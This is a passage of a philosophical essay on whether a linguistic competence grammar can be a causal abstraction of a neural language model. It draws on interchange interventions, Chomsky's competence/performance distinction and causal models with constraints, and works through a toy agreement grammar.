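# Whether a competence grammar can be a causal abstraction of a neural network

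## Competence grammars, neural networks and causal abstraction

A generative grammar is a finite system of rules that assigns structures to the sentences of a language. Linguists offer such grammars as descriptions of what a speaker knows. Artificial neural networks process language through long sequences of arithmetic, using constants that training has adjusted until the output is good. They contain no written rules. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated system such as a network. To test the simple model, an investigator changes something inside the network, makes the matching change in the model, and checks whether the two still agree.

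The obvious difficulty with using a grammar as the simple model is that a grammar describes structures and seems to have no working parts to change. A very small grammar shows the problem.

### A five-rule grammar

The grammar has these rules:

```
S     → NP[n] VP[n]
NP[n] → D N[n]
NP[n] → D N[n] PP
PP    → P NP[m]
VP[n] → V[n]
```

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase; D, N, P and V stand for determiner, noun, preposition and verb. An arrow means that the symbol on the left may consist of the symbols on the right, in that order. The letters n and m each stand for "singular" or "plural", and a letter that occurs twice in one rule must have the same value both times. The only determiner is "the" and the only preposition is "to". The nouns are "key", "cabinet" and their plurals, and the verb is "rusts" in the singular and "rust" in the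 plural.

Grammars commonly use shared letters to enforce agreement. *Building Feature Based Grammars*, a chapter in the textbook for NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, introduces them as a way to reduce the number of rules. Without the letters, a grammar needs separate singular and plural copies of each rule, so the five rules above would become ten. If the grammar also distinguished first, second and third person, it would need six times as many rules.

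In the tree for "the keys to the cabinet rust", the top node, S, branches into a plural NP and a plural VP. The plural NP consists of the determiner "the", the plural noun "keys", and a PP. The PP consists of the preposition "to" and a singular NP, which consists of "the" and "cabinet". The plural VP consists of only the plural verb "rust". The tree uses each of the five rules once. Linguists call such a tree the structural description that the grammar assigns to the sentence.

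If "rusts" replaces "rust", the grammar excludes the sentence because no tree fits it. A singular verb must be in a singular VP, and the rule for S then requires a singular NP beside that VP. But the only NP that covers all of "the keys to the cabinet" takes its number from "keys", which is plural. The singular noun "cabinet" is next to the verb but makes no difference, because a PP in this grammar has no number to pass on. An NP may contain a PP, and a PP always contains an NP, so there is no longest sentence. The rules determine the form of the verb however many nouns come between it and its subject.

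### Competence and performance

Competence grammars take their name from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) defines competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as the actual use of language in concrete situations. A grammar describes the competence of an idealised speaker who knows the language perfectly and has no lapses of memory or attention. Real speakers may be unable to put the knowledge it attributes to them into words. Performance depends on competence and many other factors, which is why recordings of ordinary talk are full of false starts and broken rules. Chomsky added that a generative grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer.

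Errors in subject-verb agreement are a good example of slips. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) summarises experiments that the psychologists Bock and Miller published in 1991, in which people asked to continue the phrase "the key to the cabinets" often used "are" instead of "is". Psychologists call the misleading noun, here "cabinets", an attractor. Attractors affect readers too. Readers slow down at a verb that does not match its subject, but they slow down less when an attractor is present. A linguist who accepts the distinction between competence and performance will not add a rule to the grammar that lets verbs agree with attractors, because on this view the speakers know the rule and something else interfered when they used it.

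### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The usual design is the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes in three stages. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that had 512 entries in the original transformer. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text. The last stage converts the final vector at a position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The intermediate numbers computed for a particular input are the network's activations. Its weights are the numbers used in these calculations that were set in training and stay the same for every input.

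Information moves between positions through an operation called attention. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin give first, attention at position i computes

a_i = Σ α_ij x_j, summed over all positions j up to and including i.

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and α_ij is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger the more similar x_i and x_j are. Each layer of a full transformer runs several such operations in parallel, with learned measures of similarity. After "the keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb from the column of vectors above "cabinet". For the model to prefer "rust" because "keys" is plural, attention must have carried information about "keys" to that column from three positions earlier.

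Researchers test subject-verb agreement by comparing the probabilities a model gives to different verb forms. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) uses sentences such as "The farmers near the clerk know many people". A model passes an item only if it gives the matching verb form the higher probability for both the plural and the singular subject. According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), language models do well on simple sentences but worse overall when an attractor, such as "clerk" here, comes between subject and verb. They also take longer in training to reach their best performance on sentences with attractors. The drop varies across these sentences, which may mean that the models rely on narrower patterns rather than a general rule.

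A perfect score would not show how a network arrives at its verbs, either. In every sentence of the five-rule grammar, the subject noun is the first noun, so a procedure that copied the number of the first noun would get every verb right without forming any phrases. Finding out how the network does it requires examining its internal computations.

### Causal models and alignments

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory with a task that has nothing to do with language. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. The paper calls this task hierarchical equality because the answer depends on whether two relations are the same. An obvious way to solve it is to decide whether the shapes in each pair match, and then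 compare the two results.

That procedure is a causal model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables with one mechanism for each, where a mechanism is a function that fixes its variable's value from the values of other variables. The procedure has seven variables. X1 to X4 hold the shapes, Y1 and Y2 hold the verdicts on the first and second pairs, and Z holds the answer. The mechanism of Y1 returns True when X1 and X2 are equal, that of Y2 does the same for X3 and X4, and that of Z returns True when Y1 and Y2 are equal. Running the model means computing the values in order, starting from the inputs. The model has exactly one solution because its variables don't depend on one another in a circle, whereas a model with circular dependence can have several solutions or none.

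An intervention overrides a mechanism from outside. In the simplest case, the investigator holds a variable at a chosen value. If Y2 is fixed at True, for example, X3 and X4 no longer matter, and Z depends only on Y1. Supplying an input is also an intervention, because it sets the values of X1 through X4.

A neural network is a causal model too, only a much larger one. Its variables are the activations, and its mechanisms are the arithmetic that produces each activation from earlier ones. To compare it with the small model one needs an alignment, which assigns to each high-level variable a group of the network's variables, together with a translation from the activations in that group to values of the high-level variable. Some activations may belong to no group. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network, under that alignment, when

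τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the alignment covers. L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level one. L_i is the network after the intervention i, and Run(L_i) is the complete set of values that it then computes. The function τ (tau) translates those values into values of the high-level variables. The function ω (omega) translates the intervention itself, so that ω(i) is the matching intervention on H, and Run(H_ω(i)) is what H computes after it. In words: changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and running the small model. If i does no more than supply an input, the condition requires that the two models agree in the ordinary way. The interventions on intermediate variables are what make it a test of how the network gets its answers.

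### An interchange intervention, step by step

Setting an activation to an arbitrary number might put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. In an interchange intervention, the investigator avoids this by running the network on a base input but setting one part of it to the value that part has on a second input, the source.

In the example Geiger and colleagues depict, the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and the source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. The intervention takes Y1 from the source.

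| Run of the high-level model | Y1: first pair same? | Y2: second pair same? | Z: answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | True | False | False |
| Source input | False | True | False |
| Base input, with Y1 from the source | False | False | True |

For the base input, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. With Y1's value taken from another input, both pairs count as different, so the answer becomes True.

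Geiger and colleagues also built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, and the same swap works in its numbers. Each shape enters as two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. Four neurons in the next layer subtract the first two shapes from each other, coordinate by coordinate and in both directions, and replace any negative result with zero. Another four do the same for the last two shapes. The alignment assigns the first group to Y1 and the second group to Y2. Write p for the sum of the first four activations and q for the sum of the second four; each sum is zero exactly when its pair matches. The rest of the network in effect computes

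|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q), where ε is a small positive number.

With these shapes, the result is above zero only when one pair matches and the other does not, so a positive result stands for False. With ε = 0.01, the first four neurons have the values (0, 0, 0, 0) on the base input, and the second four have the values (1.494, 0, 0, 0.123). This makes p = 0 and q = 1.617, and the result is about 0.016, which means False. On the source input, the first four neurons have the values (0, 0.757, 0.824, 0). Copying these four values into the base run raises p to 1.581 and leaves q at 1.617. The result falls to about −3.13, which means True, as the high-level model predicted.

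The inputs are well chosen because the answers to the base and the source are both False. If the four neurons held the network's final answer instead of its result for the first pair, the swap would only replace one False with another. An output of True must therefore combine part of one run with part of the other.

One successful swap proves little by itself, because the 81 possible inputs give 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. The hand-built network agrees with its algorithm on all 6,561 pairs, so it scores 100%. If base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. According to an introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab, networks with perfect behaviour can still fall short on interchange interventions.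 If a network scores below 100%, the high-level model is at most an approximate abstraction of it.

Scores also need a baseline. Suppose a network solves the task perfectly, but the investigator has aligned Y1 with neurons that do nothing. Swapping these neurons never changes the output. If bases and sources are drawn evenly from the 81 inputs, Y1 has the same value in both runs in five cases out of nine. The high-level answer does not change in those cases either, so the useless alignment scores about 56%.

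Networks that learn a task from data are rarely as tidy as those built by hand. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, in a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers could not match the algorithm to separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations, so that each high-level variable corresponded to a set of directions rather than to particular neurons. Such a rotation is a mild redescription of the network, but the more freedom an investigator has in redescribing it, the easier it becomes to find a description that fits a favoured model. How much freedom to allow is still disputed.

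### Structures on one side, mechanisms on the other

Testing the five-rule grammar this way requires specifying its variables and mechanisms. The inputs and output are easy to specify, since the inputs are the words before the verb and the output is the verb's number. To read the output off a language model, one can check whether "rust" or "rusts" has the higher probability. The nodes of the tree are natural candidates for the variables in between. An investigator might then take "the keys to the cabinet", set the number of the whole noun phrase to singular, and ask what should happen to the verb.

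Suppose an investigator makes the noun phrase singular while its noun is still "keys". If the number of the verb phrase is a function of the number of the noun phrase, the verb becomes "rusts". But the rule S → NP[n] VP[n] only requires the two numbers to be equal, and it would also be satisfied if the verb phrase fixed the number of the noun phrase. The grammar also contains no tree in which a singular noun phrase has "keys" as its noun, so it assigns no structure to the situation the investigator has created. It specifies which structures are permitted, but not the mechanisms behind them. Causal abstraction requires a defined outcome for every intervention that the alignment covers, and Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a computational model must have a causal reading before one can ask whether a system implements it.

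There are four main proposals for closing the gap. The first is to test a parser, a procedure that computes the structures the grammar assigns to strings of words, so that the grammar enters the causal model as a component of the parser. The second is to treat the steps of a derivation, the rule applications by which the grammar licenses a sentence, as the variables of the causal model. The third is to keep the grammar free of steps and read it as a set of constraints on which internal representations the network can have together. The fourth is to look for each rule in a lasting state of the network, such as a pattern in its weights. If this proposal is right, altering that state will change how the network treats every sentence to which the rule applies.

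## Whether a grammar describes a process

Most linguists deny that a grammar is a list of instructions, but they disagree about what it describes instead. The arrows in the five-rule grammar do look like instructions to start with S, replace it with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and continue until only words remain. If the grammar were a list of instructions, it would describe a process, and an investigator could look for that process in a network.

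### What "generate" means

Chomsky took the word "generate" from logic, where it was familiar from Emil Post's theory of combinatorial systems. In *Aspects*, a grammar generates a sentence with a certain structural description if it assigns that description to the sentence, and the word means nothing more. A grammar therefore determines a set of pairs, each consisting of a string of words s and a tree t:

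R = {(s, t) : the grammar assigns t to s}.

R contains several pairs for an ambiguous string and none for an ungrammatical one. A description of R is declarative if it specifies which pairs are in R but not how anyone would get from s to t, or from a thought to s.

A derivation produces a tree step by step, but these need not be the steps a speaker or hearer takes. A derivation of "the keys to the cabinet rust" starts from S and takes five rule applications, not counting the choice of words. The rule for S comes first. The rule for the subject has to precede the rule for the PP inside it, which has to precede the rule for "the cabinet". But the rule for the verb phrase can apply at any point after the first step, so the sentence has four derivations, all with the same tree, and nothing in the grammar favours one of them. All four also begin with the plural version of the rule for S, before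 there is any noun, whereas a reader learns the number from "keys". According to Chomsky, saying that a sentence has a certain derivation implies nothing about how a speaker or hearer would construct it.

The transformational grammars of the 1960s did fix an order, since some of their rules for turning one tree into another had to apply before others. Berwick and Weinberg (1983), in *The role of grammars in models of language use*, quote Chomsky's 1968 remark that linguists may describe a grammar as a system of ordered processes but may not take it for "a description of the successive acts of a performance model".

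On Berwick and Weinberg's reading, a grammar still constrains a theory of parsing. It specifies the function that a parser has to compute, which takes a string and returns its structural descriptions, but leaves the choice of algorithm open. Even this requirement may be too strong for real parsers. Berwick and Weinberg recall an example from Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller of a machine that contains every rule of a grammar but has only a small memory for unfinished phrases. Because it fails on sentences that nest too deeply, such as "the key that the guest that the porter saw dropped rusts", it computes only part of the function that the grammar specifies.

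### Rules that build trees and statements about trees

Grammars may seem to describe a process only because they are written as rules with arrows, in which case another notation would remove that appearance. Pullum recommends such a notation in *Theorizing About the Syntax of Human Language* (2020). He describes a generative grammar, also called generative-enumerative, as some initial objects together with operations for making new objects out of old ones. The language is exactly what the operations could construct. The model-theoretic grammar he recommends is a finite, unordered set of statements, each true or false of any given tree. A tree is well formed if all the statements are true of it.

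In this second form, the five-rule grammar's agreement rule becomes three statements. A child of a node is a node directly below it.

1. If an S has an NP and a VP as children, the NP is plural exactly when the VP is plural.
2. If an NP has an N as a child, the NP is plural exactly when the N is plural.
3. If a VP has a V as a child, the VP is plural exactly when the V is plural.

In logical notation, the first is

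∀x ∀y ∀z [ S(x) ∧ child(x, y) ∧ NP(y) ∧ child(x, z) ∧ VP(z) → (Pl(y) ↔ Pl(z)) ],

where child(x, y) means that y is a child of x, and Pl(y) means that y is plural. Together the three statements force the subject noun and the verb to match. They put no condition on "cabinet", whose NP is the child of a PP. The grammar needs further statements about which children each node must have, because a tree without an S satisfies the first statement trivially.

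The change of form affects what a single rule can guarantee. Pullum points out that a single rule of a generative grammar guarantees nothing about the language, since everything depends on the other rules. Adding a sixth rule, S → NP[n] VP[m], to the toy grammar leaves the original rule for S in place, but "the keys rusts" now has a tree, so the grammar no longer enforces agreement. Adding a statement to a model-theoretic grammar can never readmit a tree that an earlier statement excluded. This matters for attributing one rule to a network, because a claim about one rule requires that rule to have some content of its own.

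Statements can also fail one at a time. The generative grammar assigns no tree to "the keys to the cabinet rusts" and implies nothing else about the string. Under the three statements, a tree with a plural NP and a singular VP violates only the first. If the NP is singular instead, the tree violates only the second, because "keys" is plural. If both phrases are plural, the tree violates only the third.

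Pullum counts this as an advantage, because people judge some ungrammatical sentences to be worse than others. "He are the chair of his department" contains one error, and "Him are chair of he's department" contains three. In "Either Richard or I am/is/are usually there", every form of the verb violates something. Other linguists treat such gradations as a matter of performance. Pullum replies that syntacticians themselves use several grades of ungrammaticality and explain them by how many principles a sentence violates.

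Moot (2023), in *Do model-theoretic grammars have fundamental advantages over proof-theoretic grammars?*, thinks the contrast is much smaller than Pullum makes it. (Moot calls generative grammars "proof-theoretic".) He relies on a slogan from the logician Robert Kowalski, "algorithm = logic + control". A programmer can write a grammar as a set of logical formulas. The programming language Prolog executes these formulas as a parser that works from S downwards, and a related language, Datalog, executes the same formulas as a parser that works from the words upwards. The formulas themselves contain neither procedure. Moot concludes that generative grammars are as declarative as model-theoretic ones, and that it is misleading to call them construction procedures, as Pullum does.

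A grammar can also meet both definitions, if the trees that satisfy its statements can be built up from smaller pieces. Moot finds tree-building principles even in a theory that Pullum regards as a clear case of the model-theoretic approach. Nefdt (2024), in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*, cites a 1968 proof by Thatcher and Wright that the languages of context-free grammars are exactly those definable by statements about finite trees in a certain logic. The toy grammar is context-free once its letters are spelled out, so this result covers it. Nefdt suggests that the two kinds of grammar may be alternative models of one linguistic reality.

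Rules and statements are still used differently. Parsing with rules means searching for a derivation. Statements are naturally used to check a finished tree, so someone who has only the words must first find the tree by other means. But Moot's point about control matters more for causal abstraction. Neither notation determines what a system computes first or which values depend on which, so rewriting the grammar does not supply the missing mechanisms.

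### Knowledge that another system uses

Whether a grammar could still correspond to something inside a speaker or a network depends on what the grammar describes. Chomsky takes it to describe a state of mind. He calls linguistics "mentalistic" because its aim is to discover a mental reality underlying behaviour, and he thinks every speaker has internalised a grammar. He expects a reasonable model of language use to include that grammar as a basic component, but says the grammar does not determine how the rest of the model works.

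On this view, investigators should use the model of language use, which includes the grammar as one part, as the high-level causal model they align with a network. The view also implies that something in the system carries the grammar, so investigators can look for it with a causal test.

It is hard to tell what counts as finding a competence grammar in a neural network. Phillips and Lewis (2013), in *Derivational Order in Syntax*, complain that talk of "what a speaker knows" gives little help in interpreting the details of a theory. For example, many theories derive the question "What did John buy?" by first combining "what" with the verb and then moving "what" to the front. Phillips and Lewis distinguish three views on how to interpret such a derivation.

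A literalist believes that speakers have a mental system that can carry out these operations in this order, although they seldom use it in ordinary conversation. If so, each step is an event that an investigator could look for and interfere with. A formalist holds that the mind may contain all the trees in the derivation, related to one another as the theory describes, without having built them in that order. An investigator could then align the trees with internal states, but not the steps with a sequence of events. An extensionalist holds that the grammar only characterises a function that separates the sentences of the language from everything else. On this view, the rules and trees are parts of how the grammar characterises that function, so there is no reason to expect any of them inside the speaker.

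Chomsky's statements do not fit neatly under any of these headings. Unlike a literalist, he rejects the inference from derivations to mental operations. But he also writes that speakers have mastered a system of rules, a claim an extensionalist cannot accept. Phillips and Lewis note that a strict extensionalist cannot even say that children learn the individual parts of a grammar.

Derivations may also matter to psychology without being sequences of events. In *What sort of cognitive hypothesis is a derivational theory of grammar?*, Hunter (2019) argues that they can contribute testable cognitive claims beyond those that come from a theory's trees. Hunter gives an example in an earlier talk, *The empirical significance of derivational operations* (2017). Some theories treat a displaced phrase as having moved, and others as having been combined with the structure a second time. When Hunter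 added each version to the same models of reading difficulty and of learning, the predictions differed. The choice of derivational operations can therefore change predictions about behaviour, provided that a further theory connects the operations to behaviour.

### One system at different levels

Another way to relate grammar and use is to treat them as the same thing described at different levels. The vision scientist David Marr argued in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels. *Three conceptual clarifications about syntax and the brain* (Coopmans and Zaccarella, 2023) describes the computational level as what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level as the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level as the hardware. In agreement, for example, the requirement that verbs match their subjects belongs to the computational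 level. A procedure that stores the subject's number until the verb arrives would belong to the algorithmic level, and the neurons or activations that store it would belong to the implementational level.

Coopmans and Zaccarella place competence at the computational level and performance at the algorithmic level, and hold that both concern the same cognitive system. On this view, the grammar would be a more abstract description of the whole system, so a brain or network would not need one part that contains the grammar and another that uses it.

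This makes a grammar relevant to a network but does not yet make it a causal model of the network. A theory of what a system computes predicts the output for each input, but not the effect of changing an intermediate state, because intermediate states belong to the algorithm. An investigator who adopts Marr's scheme therefore has to propose an algorithm that computes what the grammar specifies, and align that algorithm, rather than the grammar, with the network.

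The scheme may also protect grammars from evidence. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that syntax is autonomous, meaning that its operations do not reduce to meaning or frequency. Some neuroscientists have found that every brain area that responds to syntax also responds to words, and they take this as evidence against autonomy. Coopmans and Zaccarella answer that autonomy is a claim about the computational level and does not predict a separate brain area. Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". But if no finding about the hardware could count against a grammar, there would be no point in testing grammars by intervening on networks.

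Coopmans and Zaccarella do not go that far. They say that theories of competence and performance should constrain each other, since they describe one system. Their point about brain areas is sound but limited. The algorithm for hierarchical equality matched directions in a trained network's activations but no separate groups of neurons, so failing to find a dedicated place for syntax is weak evidence against a syntactic computation. Repeatedly failing to find any alignment, under any reasonable redescription of the network, would be stronger evidence.

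### Derivations in real time

Phillips and Lewis equate extensionalism with a grammar at Marr's computational level, and they doubt that linguists should stop at that level. They argue that an abstract description is justified on its own when different mechanisms can realise the same abstract system. Arithmetic is the standard example, since 48 ÷ 8 is 6 on an abacus, in a computer and in someone's head. If people have only one way of putting a sentence together, separating what speakers know from how they assemble sentences is no longer justified.

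Phillips and Lewis think that speaking and understanding probably use a single structure-building procedure. Both proceed roughly from the beginning of a sentence to its end. Reading a sentence backwards is very hard or impossible, although many grammatical theories build sentences in roughly that order, starting from the most deeply embedded words. When readers misanalyse a sentence, some experiments suggest that they return to the point of the error and work through the words again in the original order. Phillips and Lewis admit that the evidence is not extensive, and adopt the single procedure as a working hypothesis because it is simpler and more falsifiable.

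Grammatical derivations would then run from left to right and describe, at some level of abstraction, the steps that people take. Phillips earlier put this as "the parser is the grammar", a slogan that he and Lewis now call misleading. Of the views considered here, this one makes a grammar the most direct candidate for alignment. It implies that after "the keys to the" a reader has already built a plural noun phrase containing an unfinished prepositional phrase, and an investigator could look for that partial structure and alter it.

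Ad Neeleman and Hans van de Koot object with a thought experiment in which two computers with quite different architectures use a language so well that nobody can tell them from native speakers. It seems right to say that both computers speak the language, and therefore share a grammar with each other and with human speakers, whatever goes on inside them. Phillips and Lewis reply that the example shows how people use phrases such as "speaks French" and reveals little about the human language faculty.

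Linguists' data give some support to treating grammar and parsing as one system. Phillips, Gaston and Huang (2021), in *Theories All the Way Down*, point out that people's judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable pass through their comprehension system, so nobody observes grammatical knowledge on its own. Linguists already allow for this when they call doubly nested sentences well formed even though they sound bad. But the role of comprehension in these judgments does not prove that there is only one system, because a separate grammar would also have to work through comprehension to affect them.

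The argument about human uniformity has little force for a neural network, because the fact that people can assemble a sentence in only one way is no evidence about how a transformer does it. A language model is a real example of the different hardware that Neeleman and van de Koot imagined, so researchers have to examine the network to find out whether it follows the human order, another order or no grammatical derivation at all.

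### Theories of expressions

Some philosophers deny that grammars are about minds. Pereplyotchik (2017), in *Psychosyntax*, contrasts Chomsky's position with those of Jerrold Katz and Michael Devitt. Katz held that sentences are abstract objects, like numbers, with no location, causes or effects. On his view, linguists discover truths about sentences by reasoning and intuition, much as mathematicians do about numbers, and which grammar a particular speaker knows is a separate question for psychologists.

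One of Katz's arguments is that the best grammar of a natural language generates more sentences than even an infinite list could hold, and that nothing in the natural world could supply so many. Pereplyotchik answers that talk of infinitely many sentences need not commit anyone to abstract objects. Linguists state general laws and set aside limits such as memory and mortality. For instance, saying that the toy grammar has no longest sentence can simply mean that no rule limits sentence length.

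If Katz is right, a grammar cannot cause anything in a network, but it might still be an abstraction of one. The procedure for comparing two pairs of shapes is also an abstract object, if anything is, and a network can still carry it out. On Katz's view, we cannot infer that a grammar describes what goes on in the speaker just because it is the correct grammar of English. But some system might still have states that correspond to the grammar's categories, which is a separate hypothesis.

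Devitt finds a similar gap for a different reason. He holds that a grammar describes concrete sounds and inscriptions in a public system of communication governed by social conventions, and explains why some of them are grammatical and others are not. On Chomsky's view, good reason to believe a grammar is also reason to think it psychologically real. Devitt requires further evidence about psychology, and he tentatively favours an account in which people understand speech without mentally representing its syntax.

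Pereplyotchik argues that this last suggestion is wrong. People tend to reuse sentence structures that they have recently heard or produced. Readers of ambiguous sentences make systematic mistakes, which psychologists explain by the trees that readers build. Recorded brain activity follows the grouping of words into phrases as well as the sounds. In a separate reply to Devitt, Pereplyotchik concludes that Devitt's scepticism about the psychological reality of grammars "cannot be sustained". But he agrees with Devitt that a grammar's success in describing a language does not show that speakers have it in their heads. The evidence for that had to come from psychological experiments.

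Chomsky's shortcut is not available for language models. Linguists developed their grammars from the judgments of human speakers, so even a grammar that correctly describes human knowledge is, for a network, a description of the text it was trained on.

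## The argument that a declarative grammar cannot be a causal abstraction

Even a grammar that describes the training text perfectly may be the wrong kind of object to compare with a network's internal computations. A short argument concludes that it is:

1. Only a causal model can be a causal abstraction of something.
2. A causal model determines what happens under every intervention that it permits.
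3. A declarative grammar does not determine this.
4. So a declarative grammar, as it stands, cannot be a causal abstraction of anything.

If the argument works, no experiment on a network could overturn it, because it depends only on what grammars and causal models are.

### Why only causal models qualify

The restriction to causal models comes from the definition of causal abstraction. The condition τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) requires intervening on the high-level model H and then running it. If this is impossible, the right-hand side has no value. Geiger and colleagues therefore define the relation only for pairs of causal models, each with its own set of interventions.

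Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a philosophical reason for the restriction. They take computational explanation to be a kind of causal explanation, which has to show what would have happened if things had been different. They otherwise accept a wide range of computational models, including automata, Python programs and even pseudocode. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, has an obvious causal reading. Its variables are the cells of the tape, and an intervention fixes a cell at a chosen symbol so that the machine can't overwrite it.

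Geiger, Harding and Icard do exclude recursive functions, however. These are the functions on whole numbers that can be built from a few simple ones, such as adding one, by a few fixed methods of combination. They are exactly the functions that Turing machines can compute, but Geiger, Harding and Icard regard them only as a mathematical way of picking out the computable functions. For example, two equations define doubling: double(0) = 0, and double(n + 1) = double(n) + 2. A machine could satisfy them by counting up in twos or by adding a zero to the end of a binary number. Similarly, the rules of a grammar define the set R of strings paired with trees, but a system could arrive at the same pairs in some other way.

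Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Piccinini, and Rusanen and Lappi, as denying that computational explanation is causal. If it is not causal, a grammar might explain something about a network without having a causal reading. But the grammar still would not be a causal abstraction of the network, and it would be unclear how interventions could help test it.

The claim that causal models determine the results of interventions is less controversial. An intervention replaces some of a model's mechanisms, and the result is another complete causal model. Its mechanisms determine which solutions it has, whether one, several or none.

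### One constraint, three causal models

The argument therefore depends on whether a grammar determines what happens under interventions. For agreement alone, let H be the number of the subject and V the number of the verb. The grammar requires that H = V, so both must be singular or both plural.

At least three causal models allow exactly these settings. In the first, V copies H (V := H), and H is the input. In the second, H copies V (H := V), and V is the input. The third contains both equations and has no input. The first two models have one solution for each value of their input, and the third has two solutions, so all three allow the same two settings. They differ under intervention. Suppose both variables start out singular.

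| Causal model | After setting V to plural | After setting H to plural |
|---|---|---|
| V := H | H singular, V plural | H plural, V plural |
| H := V | H plural, V plural | H plural, V singular |
| Both equations | H plural, V plural | H plural, V plural |

Setting V replaces its mechanism. In the model V := H, this removes the only connection between the variables, so H stays singular. In the other two models, H := V still holds, so H becomes plural. No two rows of the table are the same, even though the grammar is true of all three models when nobody intervenes.

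The constraint H = V does not determine what happens to H when someone *makes* the verb plural, as an investigator does by altering a network's activations. It only lets someone who *learns* that the verb is plural infer that H is plural too. All three models support that inference, but they give different results for the intervention.

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, show what goes wrong when a model simply keeps its constraints during an intervention. In one example, two researchers study heatstroke, one measuring temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. The combined model has one mechanism that sets the Celsius temperature from outside conditions, another that causes heatstroke at 40 °C or more, and the constraint F = 1.8C + 32. Suppose outside conditions make it 35 °C. Setting the Celsius variable to 40 correctly causes heatstroke,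 but setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the same temperature, leaves the model without a solution. The first mechanism still holds Celsius at 35, while the constraint requires it to be 40. To get the right answer, Beckers and colleagues have to add a new operation that disconnects the Celsius variable from its mechanism.

Agreement raises the same difficulty, but the remedy is less obvious. Suppose the subject noun is "keys", which makes H plural, and an investigator sets V to singular. If H keeps its mechanism and the constraint stays in force, there is no solution. The investigator could disconnect H from the noun, so that H becomes singular, or drop the constraint and accept a plural subject with a singular verb. Disconnecting is clearly right for the two temperatures because they are one quantity in different units, but a subject and a verb can differ in number, as they do when people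 say "the key to the cabinets are".

Other interventions are ambiguous. Beckers and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of several kinds. If someone changes only the total, the constraint does not determine which kinds have changed. Similarly, if an investigator makes the verb phrase of "the keys to the cabinet rust" singular and asks for a tree that the grammar permits, infinitely many trees qualify, including those for "the key to the cabinet rusts" and "the cabinet rusts".

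### Where the direction comes from

Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, describe how constraints can become causal claims with one small addition, a statement of which variables are fixed from outside the system. Their example is the temperature of a room, X1, and the reading of a thermometer in it, X2, with the constraint X1 − X2 = 0. The constraint alone doesn't determine which variable causes the other. If the modeller declares that X1 is fixed from outside, then X1 causes X2, and if X2 is fixed instead, then X2 causes X1. The second choice would be realistic only in an odd case, such as a broken thermometer whose reading someone uses to adjust the heating.

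When there are more variables, Herbert Simon's 1953 algorithm can extend the direction to the whole system. It solves the equations that can be solved on their own, substitutes the results into the remaining equations, and repeats. Blom and colleagues prove that if the equations solved at each step have a unique solution, the resulting order correctly predicts the effects of certain interventions.

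The toy grammar is simple enough to do this by hand. For a sentence with the structure of "the keys to the cabinet rust", its agreement conditions amount to three equations between numbers:

noun = noun phrase, noun phrase = verb phrase, verb phrase = verb.

If the noun is fixed from outside, it determines the noun phrase, which determines the verb phrase, which determines the verb. If the verb is fixed instead, the direction of each dependency is reversed.

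Either direction of influence determines what happens when an investigator makes the noun phrase singular while its noun is "keys". If influence runs from noun to verb, the intervention suspends the equation between the noun and the noun phrase, and the verb becomes "rusts". If influence runs from verb to noun, the intervention suspends the equation between the noun phrase and the verb phrase, so the verb stays "rust" and "keys" becomes "key". Choosing a direction therefore means choosing which of the grammar's conditions an intervention suspends. The grammar provides no basis for this choice, because all its conditions have the same status.

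The order also depends on the shape of the tree. These equations take that shape as given, but someone who has only the words would first have to find it.

Linguists have a good reason to leave the direction out. "Sheep" has the same form in the singular and the plural. A speaker who wants to talk about several sheep already has a plural subject in mind, and so says "the sheep are". A hearer who doesn't know how many sheep there are cannot tell from "the sheep" whether the subject is singular or plural, and finds out from "are". The speaker needs to go from H to V, and the hearer from V to H. A grammar that built in either direction would be a less suitable description of what speakers and hearers both know.

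A network's design can rule out some directions, and the grammar does not reveal which ones. In the transformer described earlier, the vectors above "sheep" cannot depend on "are", because attention never draws on later positions. If an investigator aligns H with those vectors and V with the verb in the input, the model H := V must fail, even if the network always uses "are" to interpret the sentence correctly. For this model to succeed, H, the hearer's conclusion about the subject, would have to be aligned with the vectors above "are" or a later word.

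One might still hope to keep the grammar as a list of constraints and add directions less intrusively. In *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018) develop causal models that specify the interventions under which each constraint still holds. They designed these models for systems such as chemical reactions that have settled into equilibrium. In one reaction, one constraint holds unless the experimenter fixes the concentration of a substance S. Another, which keeps the sum of two other concentrations constant, fails if the experimenter fixes either of the two.

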